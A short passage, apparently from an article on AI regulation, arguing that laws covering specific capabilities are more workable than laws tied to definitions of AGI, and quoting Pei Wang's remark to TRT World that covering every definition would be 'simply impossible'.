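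Specific terms are better for most decisions of this kind. Pei Wang told TRT World that a regulation covering every definition of AGI would be "simply impossible", and a law about particular capabilities avoids this problem. But such a law covers only the capabilities its drafters thought of, so regulators would still have a reason to measure how quickly a system can learn new ones.
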